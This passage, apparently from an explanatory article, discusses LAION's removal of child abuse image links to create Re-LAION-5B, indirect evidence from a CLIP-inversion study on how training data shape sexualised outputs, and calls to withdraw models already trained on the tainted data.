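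There is little evidence on how cleaning the training data changes a model. LAION's announcement gives no results for a model retrained on Re-LAION-5B. The 2,236 links are fewer than one in two million entries, too few to noticeably affect ordinary benchmark scores, but the broader removal of sexual content could affect what a model associates with people. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) provides indirect evidence from images generated so that CLIP would match them to a given prompt. Some harmless prompts, including celebrities' names, produced sexual images, but less often with a model trained on LAION-2B than with models trained on LAION-400M or OpenAI's data. This suggests that the training data matter, though all three datasets predate the clean-up.

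Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel welcomed LAION's revision but wanted the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. The company Runway ML removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, the same week.
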